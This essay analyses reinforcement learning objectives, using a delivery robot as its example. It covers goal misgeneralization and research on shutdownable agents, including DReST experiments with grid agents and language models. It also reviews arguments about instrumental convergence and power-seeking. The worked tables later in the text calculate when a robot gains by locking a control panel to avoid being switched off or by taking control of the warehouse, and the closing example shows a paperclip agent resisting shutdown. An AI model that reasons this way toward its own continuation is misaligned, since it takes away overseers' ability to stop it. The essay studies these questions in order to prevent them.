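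Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, apply the idea to goals with dead ends, where an agent must reach a target before it enters an unsafe region. An aircraft that must reach its destination without a collision is one example. They show that adding a discount amounts to maximising the chance that the agent reaches the target before it enters the unsafe region and before an independent random time. They also point out that the discounted score does not depend on when failures happen, so the loading-dock robot scores 0 whether it falls at step 5 or step 500.

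The result extends beyond 0-or-1 utilities. A lemma in *Mismatched No More* (2021) shows that any discounted return equals, up to a constant factor, the average reward at the last step of an episode of random length. If each reward depends only on the current state, the discounted sum is therefore a utility over the state in which the episode ends, with the end time chosen at random. A robot that stays at the dock for longer scores more because the episode is more likely to end while it is there.

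Other patterns of stopping give other schedules of reward. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) shows that when episode lengths are random, the average return weights each step's reward by the probability that the episode lasts that long. With a hard deadline, every episode ends exactly at the deadline. The soft deadline in the earlier example, with full value until step 10 and 0.01 less for each later step, corresponds to an episode that is equally likely to end at any step from 10 to 109. But no stopping rule can reproduce a schedule that gives more reward for arriving later, as when nobody can receive a delivery before noon, because the probability that an episode is still running can't rise with time.

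This flexibility again raises the question of what justifies the discount factor. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) lists cases in which the discount factor describes something real, including a preference for earlier rewards and a risk that an outside event ends the process. If the warehouse loses power in 1% of steps, the table above forecasts where the robot will stop. If the power is reliable, a robot on the short route ends up at the dock 90% of the time and in the pit 10% of the time, and the utility applies to a stop that never happens. An owner who wants the robot at the dock at the end of the shift should still prefer the long route.

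The equivalence also holds only for averages. A real run that reaches the dock at step 20 has a discounted score of 0.818. In the random-stop version, the same trip scores either 1 or 0, with an average of 0.818. The discounted objective therefore still fails the pair test in the original warehouse and passes only in an imagined one with the same layout and an added risk of interruption.

### Objectives defined by the random date

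Some goal-conditioned research starts from the random stopping time instead of deriving it from a reward. In *C-Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020) wanted agents to predict and control their future states without a reward function. They define the future state as the one in which the episode would end if it stopped at a random step drawn from a geometric distribution. When positions are continuous, the chance of being at one exact point is usually zero, so they use a probability density, which can be greater than 1. The chance of being inside a small region around the goal is an ordinary probability.

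In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set the reward at each step to 1 − γ times the probability (or density) of being at the goal at the next step. They prove that the discounted return then equals the discounted occupancy of the goal, and describe the objective as going to the goal and staying there. For these objectives, the final-state reading is exact even if the agent can leave the goal, because they measure whether the agent is at the goal at the random date.

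The training method also uses the random date directly. The program picks a moment in a recorded trajectory, draws a number of steps from the geometric distribution and looks up the state that many steps later. A neural network learns to tell such states from unrelated ones. At the optimum, its output gives the discounted return, up to a factor that depends only on the goal. The recorded episode doesn't stop at the chosen step, so the random date is part of how the program samples data, not something that happens to the robot.

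Later work has kept this definition. In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) state their objective as maximising the goal's probability under the discounted occupancy. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) train a model to generate the state the agent would be in if it were stopped at a random time. They use the generated states as extra goals for agents that learn by imitating recorded behaviour. On navigation tasks that require combining parts of different recordings, the average success rate rose from 31% to 79%.

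Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PRTS*, adapt the method to robots that follow written instructions. Because an instruction isn't a state that the program can look up some steps later, they assume that each demonstration ends in success and weight each of its steps by γ raised to the number of steps remaining. This weight is again the discounted reward on arrival. Yang and colleagues get the same quantity by ending each episode at the goal, which reduces the discounted occupancy to the average of γ^T.

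### Where the random-stop reading fails

The reading requires the chance of stopping to be the same in every state and after every action. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* warns that a constant discount may be inaccurate when termination depends on the state or action. Suppose the power fails in 1% of steps, but the robot can spend 2 steps at a fuse box to prevent all further failures. A robot that values only being at the dock at the end should fix the fuse box and take the long route, which raises its chance of success from 85.6% to 98%. Suppose another robot has reliable power and a discount factor of 0.99. Nothing it does at a fuse box can change its discount factor, so the detour only lowers its score, from 0.856 to 0.839. The two robots behave alike only if neither can affect the risk of failure.

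Chatterjee and colleagues describe an effect that can reveal whether an agent influences the length of its episodes. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the best policy if all episodes have the same length, but it can if the agent's choices affect when an episode ends. Without discounting, and with a reward of 1 at the dock, the robot's long route scores 1 and its short route 0.9. Subtracting 0.01 per step until the robot arrives or falls changes the scores to 0.80 for the long route and 0.85 for the short one. In 50-step episodes that continue after arrival, the same change would lower both scores by 0.5, so the long route would still score higher.

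Ribera Borrell and colleagues give a formula that explains the change:

average return = average number of steps × average reward per step

The second factor is an average over all the steps the policy takes, pooled across episodes. With a penalty of 1 at every step, this factor is −1 for every policy, so only episode length matters. That is why the robot with undiscounted step penalties did best by driving into the nearest pit.

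Adding a discount to these penalties brings back a random-stop reading, but for a different goal. The robot is penalized only while it is on the warehouse floor, so its total discounted penalty is the probability of being on the floor at the random date, divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, that is 4.9 for the short route and 18.2 for the long one. This is a final-state utility, but it ranks the pit equal to the dock, because it rewards the robot for getting off the floor rather than for reaching the dock as instructed. If the penalties continue in the pit, the total depends on the chance of not being at the dock, which matches the intended goal. Without a discount, the chance of stopping is zero, so there is no random date.

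Any-time success causes a different problem when the robot can leave the dock. *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) relates discounted occupancy to arrival time without assuming that the goal is absorbing, and *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) works through the same derivation:

discounted occupancy of the goal = E[γ^T] × discounted occupancy when starting at the goal

Runs that never arrive count as 0 in the average. The formula assumes that the policy depends only on the current state, so the arrival time doesn't affect what happens afterward. The second factor is 1 if the agent always stays, which reduces the formula to the earlier result, and smaller if the agent sometimes leaves.

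Suppose the robot reaches the dock at step 5, stays for 5 steps and then leaves for good. With γ = 0.99, a discounted any-time rule gives it a score of γ⁵ = 0.951. This is the probability that the robot has reached the dock by the random stopping time. The probability that it is at the dock at that time is only 0.951 × 0.049, or about 5%. Its position at the stopping time therefore isn't enough to determine whether it has visited the dock. To write the score as a utility over final states, we need the random stopping time to account for the discount and a bit in the state to record the visit.

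Safety conditions also need both a random stop and an expanded state. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) train controllers to reach a target without first entering a forbidden region. Their score combines how close the system gets to the target with its worst safety violation up to that point, rather than summing rewards. They treat the discount factor as the chance that the episode continues, and prove that success is possible from every starting state where the discounted method predicts it, though the method may miss others. The random stop explains the discount, but the worst violation so far still depends on the trajectory, so the state must include it for the score to depend only on the final state.

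## Testing what a trained agent has come to value

A trained policy can score well on the designer's objective in the training environment while pursuing something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

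Even if a goal-reaching reward is a utility over states, an agent trained on it may not have that utility. Testing this requires watching the agent in situations where the candidate utilities would lead to different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these situations distinguishing levels, and considers the risk of goal misgeneralization greatest when they are almost absent from training but common after deployment. The loading-dock robot could easily be in that position. If its training warehouse had only one route and every episode ended at the dock, it had no chance to learn whether it should reach the dock quickly, just visit it, or stay there.

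### Tests that separate the candidates

Suppose the robot's behaviour in training fits five utilities:

- *End there*: 1 for being at the dock at the last step.
- *Discounted speed*: 0.95^T for arriving at step T.
- *Step penalty*: −1 for each step until the robot arrives.
- *Have visited*: 1 for touching the dock at any step.
- *Remain*: 1 for every step at the dock.

The table shows whether the robot should take the 5-step or the 20-step route under each utility. The short route works 90% of the time, except in the first row. Episodes continue after arrival, and also after a fall unless the row has a different rule.

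| Test | End there | Discounted speed | Step penalty | Have visited | Remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes certain, 50 steps | either | short | short | either | short |
| Short route risky, 50 steps | long | short | short | long | short |
| Short route risky, 200 steps | long | short | long | long | long |
| The same, but a fall ends the episode | long | short | short | long | long |
| Limit of 12 or 50 steps with equal chance, clock hidden | short | short | short | short | short |
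| After arrival, a token worth 0.1 lies 3 steps from the dock | fetches it and returns | fetches it | fetches it | fetches it | stays |

The second, third and last rows are enough to tell all five apart. The fourth row changes only the step-penalty robot's choice, because a fall now stops its penalties.

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a robot that is indifferent between the routes still has to take one and may take the short one every time. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X, and as lacking a preference if it would choose at random. This makes preferences observable, but it counts an arbitrary habit as a preference. A better test makes the robot give something up for speed, as the second row does. The tester can also lower the short route's reliability until the robot switches.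 Switching at 46% reliability matches a discount factor of 0.95, and switching at 86% matches 0.99.

Hiding the clock can make every candidate objective look like a preference for speed. If the limit is equally likely to be 12 or 50 steps, the long route fails half the time, so even a robot that cares only about ending at the dock should take the short route. If the same robot can see that it has 50 steps left, it should take the long route.

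Real agents also make mistakes, so one choice is weak evidence. Langosco and colleagues suggest first checking that the agent seems to be pursuing a goal at all, then weighing each candidate by how probable it makes the observed behaviour. Suppose the five candidates start out equally likely, and the robot takes the action that is best under its utility 90% of the time. If it takes the risky route in the 50-step test and then stays at the dock when it could fetch the token, the probability of *remain* rises from 20% to about 80%. The result depends on the assumed error rate and on the list of candidates, which may omit the right one.

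### Habits, unfamiliar conditions and missing clocks

A trained agent can keep a habit after it stops being useful. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests, where opening a chest used up one key and only opening chests gave a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Collecting the spare keys gave no reward and delayed the rewards from the chests, which lowered the agent's discounted return. Discounting the training reward evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will collect rewards quickly in new conditions.

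*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the influence of training history more directly, using agents that learn in successive stages to pursue one goal object or two different ones. Training history could also matter for a robot trained first with a heavy discount and then without one, since its hurry might be left over from the first stage.

An agent can also reach a goal often through habit, so its success rate may not show what it values. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent didn't seek out the randomly placed coin and kept moving to the right, past it, but still got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

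In some unfamiliar conditions, the training reward doesn't determine which behaviour is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs where the red line blocked the way. The training reward had never favoured colour over shape, so the choice reflected how the agent learned. Similarly, if every training episode ended when the robot reached the dock, what it does after arriving may be an accident of how it learned.

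More varied training can remove some of this ambiguity. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training. A few episodes in which the fast route is wrong might therefore teach the robot not to hurry, but 2% may not be enough.

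An agent's behaviour after it reaches a goal is especially easy to misread. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, the humanoid fell over at the goal, while the ant overshot, turned back and stayed. Both had trained on the same first-touch objective, so the difference doesn't show that the ant valued remaining and the humanoid didn't. Each policy's inputs were only the current state and the goal, with no record of whether the agent had already been there. Just outside the goal, the ant acted as if it had never arrived, so it went back. Similarly, a robot that values having visited the dock will look like one that values staying there if its inputs don't record the visit.

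The same problem arises when testing whether an agent cares about time. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that acts on a memory of its history, so for a given goal it has the same choice probabilities after any two histories that leave the same memory. The paper proves that if two hidden environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories when it reaches that state. A robot with no clock and no way to count steps can't respond to a deadline, however much it would gain by doing so, and its failure to hurry is therefore not evidence that it is indifferent to time.

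Looking inside the agent may also fail to show what it values. Langosco and colleagues found that the component of the CoinRun agent that chose actions had learned to move right, while the component that estimated future reward had learned to value a location. A tester who read the agent's value estimates could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who watched it play.

### Choosing between short and long episodes

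The experiments closest to the two-route test come from research on shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to collect coins in small grids. Each run ended after a set number of steps unless the agent extended it by stepping on a button. The agent could see its own position and which coins and buttons remained, but not the current step number.

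The researchers compared two rewards. Default agents received each coin's value. For the other agents, the reward was designed to remove preferences between runs of different lengths. The researchers call it DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. It groups runs into batches, and the reward for a coin of value c in run i of a batch is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs in the batch that had the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most the agent could collect at the chosen length, and λ is 0.9. If there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the short one twice, the multiplier for the third run is 0.9 for another short run and 1.11 for a long one. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length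 with equal probability and then collect as much as that length allows.

They measured the randomness of the choice by its entropy, which is 0 if an agent always picks the same run length and 1 if it picks two lengths equally often. In the main grid, where the longer run offered a more valuable coin, ten default agents averaged 0.199, and ten DReST agents averaged 0.9945. An agent with an entropy of 0.199 picks the rarer length about 3% of the time. They also measured usefulness, the discounted value of the coins an agent collected as a share of the best possible for the length it chose. It was 0.936 for default agents and 0.900 for DReST agents.

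Two of the smaller grids, with γ = 0.9, come nearest to the robot's choice. One had a single coin that the agent could collect in either a short or a long run. The other had two coins of equal value, one for each run length. In both grids, default agents consistently chose the short run. This doesn't necessarily show a preference for speed, because a run continues after the agent collects a coin, so its length isn't the time taken to reach the coin. The default reward also gives nothing for ending a run early. If pressing the button delays the coin, the discount alone would favour not pressing it. If it doesn't, the choice may be only a habit. Moves in these grids also have no random outcomes, so the agents never had to choose between a fast but risky option and a slow but certain one.

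Other grids show how the effects of imperfect training can look like a preference. In one, the most valuable coin was far away and neither kind of agent learned to collect it, but their low usefulness scores show that they were missing something better. In another, default agents took a coin worth 1 instead of pressing the button and collecting one worth 2. At γ = 0.9, the smaller coin is the better choice only if the agent can get it at least 7 steps sooner. The usefulness score can't be used to detect a mistake here because, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also explains, it measures performance relative to the length of the run.

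*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) moved to neural networks, training them on 976 grids and testing them on 200 new ones. These agents could see the time left until shutdown. With two training methods, default agents scored 0.000 for randomness on the test grids, while DReST agents scored 0.747 and 0.769. The DReST agents also scored higher for usefulness, with 0.742 under both methods, compared with 0.667 and 0.635 for the default agents. The DReST agents' lack of a fixed preference for one trajectory length therefore carried over to new grids. These experiments differ from the earlier ones in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of seeing the time left.

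A DReST agent that picks a length at random differs from a robot whose final-state utility happens to make it indifferent between lengths. If someone makes the long route slightly better, the indifferent robot should start choosing it every time, while an agent of the kind Thornley describes should keep choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while the other stayed at 1, with γ = 1. DReST agents scored above 0.5 for randomness whenever the first coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so even with a tenfold difference in value, they still chose the less frequent length at least 11% of the time. The researchers trained new agents for each value, so this doesn't show how an already trained agent would respond to a change.

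### Language models that choose when to stop

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned language models, and found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their first results. They reran the tests with the options in random order and four larger models for the version they published in October 2026, *towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*. In training, the models chose when to be shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. A separate test offered an action that made a later shutdown more likely but lowered the quality of the work at either shutdown time. In one prompt, the action cut the possible scores from 3 and 9 to 1 and 7, but raised the average from 5.10 to 5.50.

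| Model | Randomness of chosen length, default → DReST | Takes the costly action, default → DReST | Takes it when the average gain is small, default → DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87.0% → 67.7% | 70.9% → 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98.4% → 93.4% | 90.7% → 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86.1% → 66.2% | 75.7% → 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94.4% → 75.4% | 92.9% → 71.2% |

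A model that cared only about the score of the finished work should always take the action, and default models usually did. DReST training made models take it less often in every case, though on the main test they still took it most of the time.

The results suggest that DReST did more than make every answer more random. For Qwen and Granite, the rate fell from above 50% to below it when the gain was small, which randomness alone can't cause. The DReST models still declined the action in 92% to 97% of answers when the action also lowered the average score. Raising the randomness of the untrained Qwen model's sampling changed its shutdown choices by only about two percentage points.

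The models only read about the 50,000 or 100,000 steps and never had to wait through them. The prompt also specified how their work would be scored. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent would hurry when it actually faced a delay.

### Changing the discount and watching the result

Experiments that change the discount provide evidence about real delay. Ma and colleagues tried a per-turn discount, which shortened trajectories on easy, medium and hard tasks. *IterResearch* (2025), which trains agents to research questions over many steps, used a much lighter discount of 0.995 and reports that average trajectory length fell by 5.7%. A discount on reasoning tokens also shortened the responses of the models that Ayoub and colleagues trained.

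Shorter trajectories show that the discount affected what the agents learned, but a preference for speed is only one explanation. The agents may have learned a routine with fewer steps, which they would keep even if a slower method became more reliable. They may also have become worse at long tasks, as the lower success rates of Ma and colleagues' models suggest.

A more direct test would train otherwise identical agents at several discount factors, then stop training and offer them all the same choice between a fast route that might fail and a slow route that always reaches the goal. If the agents had learned the discounted objective, those trained with heavier discounts would accept a higher risk of failure, and each agent would switch to the slow route at the level of risk implied by its discount factor. Repeating the choice with the clock hidden, and with episodes that continue after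 arrival or failure, would help rule out the other explanations. None of the experiments discussed here makes this comparison, so they don't show whether an agent trained to reach a goal quickly has come to value speed.

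## What the result means for claims about state-based utility and power-seeking

We can ask whether a trained agent's objective makes it a good example of an agent that values only states, even if we don't know what the agent has come to value. This question has three plausible answers.

One view is that a goal-reaching agent still values only the state it reaches, because it has no preference between routes that are equally fast and reliable. Suppose a robot can take either of two aisles to the loading dock, and both take 20 steps and always work. The robot values them equally, whether its designer uses discounting, a penalty for each step or a deadline. On this view, time and risk are only what the robot gives up to reach the state it values, just as someone who buys the cheaper of two identical kettles still wants only a kettle.

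Comparing aisles of equal length and risk can't show whether length matters. A shopper who would go without a kettle rather than pay £200 for one has preferences about money as well as kettles. Some common objectives also distinguish between trips of equal length. For example, two robots that finished at the dock after three steps received different totals under discounted progress rewards.

Some goal-reaching objectives, though not all, depend on more than the final state, because timing and accumulated penalties affect the score. The best evidence is the robot's optimal choice with a reward on arrival and γ = 0.99, which is to give up 10 percentage points of reliability to save 15 steps. No utility that depends only on the robot's final position and ranks the dock above the pit would favour that choice. An undiscounted reward on arrival, however, depends only on the final state if the episode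 ends there. At γ = 0.999, the score does depend on arrival time, but the safe route is still the best one.

The remaining answer is that these agents are state-based only once someone adds a clock or a mark to the state. This is mathematically correct, but largely uninformative if the added record can be as large as we like. People who give this answer and people who answer no can agree about every score the robot will get, but they disagree about whether the step at which it arrived is part of the state of the warehouse.

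### Byrnes's criterion

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests settling this by asking when the outcomes an agent cares about occur. An agent choosing between two courses of action has a preference about future states if it compares how the world will be after each one is finished, and ideally long after. Any other preference can depend on what happens along the way. Byrnes's example is a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and ends up with the original pizza. The customer is wasting money if they care only about which pizza they end up with, but is buying cheap entertainment if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth.

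On this account, preferences about future states can cover several dates, such as the years 3000 and 4000, as long as the agent's decisions don't depend much on what the universe is like while it is acting.

A reward for being at the dock at the end of the day clearly meets this criterion. A deadline meets it fairly well too, because if a truck leaves at step 20, the package's location that evening shows whether the robot succeeded. Step penalties meet it poorly, because the robot incurs them during the trip and they leave no trace at the dock.

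Discounting also does badly on the criterion, and the random-stop reading from earlier only partly fixes this. It treats the discounted score as a utility over where the robot is at a random date, but that date can fall mid-trip. On the long route, the chance of this is 1 − γ²⁰, which is 64% at γ = 0.95, 18% at γ = 0.99 and 2% at γ = 0.999. A discounted objective therefore comes closer to meeting the criterion as γ approaches 1.

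Three of the objections that commenters raised to Byrnes's proposal bear on the robot. One is that the world contains records. If a logbook lists every event, a preference about what the book says in the distant future can replace a preference about the whole history. Byrnes replied that if the agent can tamper with the book, it will, and it will behave like a typical agent pursuing a future state. If the book is perfect and nobody can tamper with it, Byrnes thinks it is more helpful to say that the agent has preferences about histories and that the book is an implementation detail. The clock in the robot's augmented state is a perfect record of this kind, so Byrnes's reply counts against the view that adding a clock makes the robot's objective state-based in any useful sense.

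The same commenter pointed out that where a course of action ends depends on how finely we divide time. Suppose the robot makes round trips throughout a 1,200-step shift, and its owner cares only about how many packages are at the dock at the end. The robot delivers 30 packages if each round trip takes 40 steps, and 20 if each takes 60. If we count each trip as a course of action, the robot seems to care about speed, but if we count the whole shift as one, it cares about a future state and hurries because that gets more packages to the dock.

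Byrnes had said that "the humans will remain in control" is not a preference about future states, because a plan that took control away and later gave it back would leave the final state unchanged. Another commenter saw it as plainly a preference about every future moment, and asked why, if several dates can matter, the dates during the action shouldn't be among them. The dwell-time rule also concerns future states in this commenter's sense, because every step it might reward lies in the future when the robot sets out. Yet the total reward depends on the trajectory.

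I think Byrnes's narrower sense is more useful for arguments about AI risk, because it picks out the agents those arguments are mainly about.

In a later comment on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, Byrnes describes the textbook utility maximiser as an agent that cares only about the distant future. An agent that cares about the future at all has reason to pursue subgoals that help with almost any aim, such as staying in operation, unless something else it cares about overrides them. Researchers call this tendency *instrumental convergence*.

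### When preventing a shutdown pays

The robot example illustrates how much this tendency depends on the details of the objective. Suppose the short route is closed, and on the long route there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off and leave it on the warehouse floor. Locking the control panel prevents this but takes 3 extra steps, so the robot is then certain to reach the dock at step 23.

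| Objective | Score if it leaves the panel alone | Score if it locks the panel | Does locking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for being at the dock at the end, with plenty of time | 0.9 | 1 | yes |
| 1 on arrival, γ = 0.99 | 0.736 | 0.794 | yes |
| 1 on arrival, γ = 0.95 | 0.323 | 0.307 | no |
| 1 for arriving within 22 steps | 0.9 | 0 | no |
| −1 per step, and shutdown ends the episode | between −20 and −18 | −23 | no |
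| −1 per step, and penalties continue after shutdown until step 50 | −23 | −23 | tie |
| −1 per step, and penalties continue after shutdown until step 200 | −38 | −23 | yes |

With a discounted reward on arrival, locking the panel is worthwhile if γ²³ > 0.9 × γ²⁰, so γ must exceed 0.9^(1/3), or about 0.965. To remove the risk, the robot should accept a delay of at most 2 steps at γ = 0.95, 10 at γ = 0.99 and 105 at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, it should accept any delay that still gets it to the dock in time.

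With a time limit of 20, 21 or 22 steps, the robot can reach the dock only by going straight there, so it can't also lock the panel. With a limit of 23 steps or more, locking the panel is worthwhile.

With step penalties, whether the robot should avoid shutdown depends on whether the penalties continue afterward. If shutdown ends the episode, it also ends the penalties, so the robot should never take extra steps to avoid it. It may even have reason to seek shutdown, just as it had reason to drive into a nearby pit. If the penalties continue until step H, leaving the panel alone gives an average total penalty of 18 + 0.1H, so locking the panel is better once H exceeds 50.

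Whether locking the panel is the best plan also depends on the robot's other options. If the short route is open and nobody threatens to switch the robot off there, a robot with γ = 0.99 should take that route for a score of 0.856 and ignore the panel. In that case, locking the panel and taking the long route is best only if γ exceeds about 0.994.

If the episode ends when the robot reaches the dock, the robot has nothing left to protect, but under a last-step rule with a distant end, it has a reason to guard its position. Suppose that at each step there is a 0.1% chance that a worker will move the robot away for good. The robot can bolt the door to keep workers out, but there is a 5% chance that it will lock itself out. Bolting the door raises its chance of success if at least 52 steps remain. Under the any-time rule, bolting the door never helps, because the robot has already succeeded.

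A robot that guards the dock may still have no reason to resist shutdown. If someone switches it off there, it is still at the dock, so it loses nothing unless being off makes it easier for someone to move it away.

### Power over final outcomes

Unlike the robot, the agents in arguments about power-seeking usually have unknown goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models agents that make a finite series of choices, with chance events in between, and end at one of at least three final outcomes. An agent's utility depends only on which outcome it reaches. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no region of possible utilities and gives zero probability to the agent valuing every outcome equally.

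In the simplest sense, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery over outcomes that the other offers, and at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then strictly more likely to choose the position with more power. Having the extra options never leaves the agent worse off, though it might not gain from them.

If the only outcomes are "dock", "floor" and "pit", locking the panel gives the robot more power in this sense. With the panel locked, it can choose any probability of ending at the dock from 0 to 100%, but with the panel unlocked, the maximum is 90%. A random agent that values the dock above the floor locks the panel. One that values the floor more can stay there either way, so it chooses at random whether to lock the panel. If exact ties between the two values have zero probability, random agents lock the panel 75% of the time.

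Now suppose that the outcomes include the arrival time, and the robot can't pause on the way. A robot that locks the panel can no longer get "dock at step 20", so neither choice offers everything that the other does. Tarsney also has a looser definition of power, which allows swapping outcomes before comparing the choices. Locking the panel still gives more power by that definition, but this guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to lock the panel as not. If the utility of each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the probability of locking falls from 75% to about 52%.

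Neither figure predicts what a real delivery robot would do, since a random agent may value arriving at step 20 completely differently from arriving at step 23. But the drop shows that although adding a clock to the state lets us say that the robot values only final states, it also removes most of the tendency towards power that the theorem gives for final states without a clock.

Tarsney's argument about survival also depends on what counts as an outcome. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could roughly match it by doing nothing, so survival offers at least as many options. The argument fails for a robot that loses a point at each step if the outcome includes the total penalty and shutdown ends the episode. A robot switched off at step 5 has a total of −5, while one that survives and does nothing keeps losing points.

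The theorems show which choice is more likely, but not how much an agent will give up for power. We can calculate this for the robot if locking the panel also carries a risk of falling into the pit. With a last-step rule and plenty of time, the robot should accept a risk of up to 10%. With a reward on arrival, it should accept up to 7.2% at γ = 0.99 and none at γ = 0.95.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds only one outcome bad gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that finds only one outcome good gets 1/3 from the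 first and 1/2 from the second. So a robot that values only the dock should prefer the second position, while a robot that only wants to avoid the pit should prefer the first.

This gap matters less for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every expected utility maximiser would find such power attractive if it could get it without giving up too much. But power takes time to acquire, and the delay may outweigh the benefit for an agent that values early success. Suppose the robot could remove the risk of shutdown only by spending 100 steps taking control of the whole warehouse. Doing so would lower its score from 0.323 to 0.002 at γ = 0.95, but raise it slightly, from 0.882 to 0.887, at γ = 0.999.

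### What utility may depend on

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, found that changing what utility may depend on can strengthen or remove instrumental convergence. In his example, an agent sees an image of four black-and-white pixels and flips one at each of 50 steps. One of its possible first actions "kills" the agent, after which nothing it does affects the image.

If reward depends on the current image and the agent maximises its long-run average, a surviving agent can choose among 16 final images, while a dead one gets a single image. For any set of rewards, survival is therefore at least as good as death under at least 16 out of 17 ways of reassigning the rewards to images. If utility can be any function of the sequence of images, survival offers about 3 × 10²⁹ sequences and death offers one, so the tendency to survive is overwhelming. But if utility can also depend on the agent's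 actions, the tendency disappears, because a dead agent can choose among as many action sequences as a living one. Its actions have no effect, but each sequence counts as a different history.

Whether dependence on the trajectory makes power-seeking more or less likely therefore depends on which features of the trajectory count. Turner has since described the result as technically correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, because reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal.

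In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to a related theorem by Turner and colleagues, which uses discounted rewards on states. In that model, shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself, so it leaves the agent with few options. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there.

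The number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do if, as a defender could argue, a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much the same and value them alike. The model's single shutdown state would then be poor evidence that agents will avoid shutdown. The robot's clock raises the same problem, since the results depend on which states we treat as different.

Thorstad also objects that agents maximise their own values, not rearranged versions of them. When we know an agent's objective, as we do for the robot, we can calculate directly whether preventing shutdown serves it. Counting possible objectives is useful only when we don't know the actual one, and even then we need a reason to think that training could easily have produced the others.

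### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Byrnes developed the criterion about future states while thinking about how to build an AI that lets people switch it off, and doubts that preferences purely about future states can achieve this. A commenter argued that preferences about what actually happens aren't enough either, because the ability to switch an AI off depends on what would happen if people tried. For example, a robot that scores well whenever button presses and shutdowns go together can get a perfect score by keeping everyone away from the button.

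Thornley proposes a different way to use preferences about trajectories. The agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, measured in steps until shutdown rather than until arrival. The robot may prefer reaching the dock at step 20 to reaching it at step 23 if both trajectories last 50 steps. But it has no preference between a trajectory that ends at step 10 and one that ends at step 50, however good or bad either is.

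This and some conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet together imply *Neutrality*, which means that the agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability between trajectory lengths. Thornley's example is an agent that values only paperclips and can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Average |
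|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both cases, so the neutral agent allows it.

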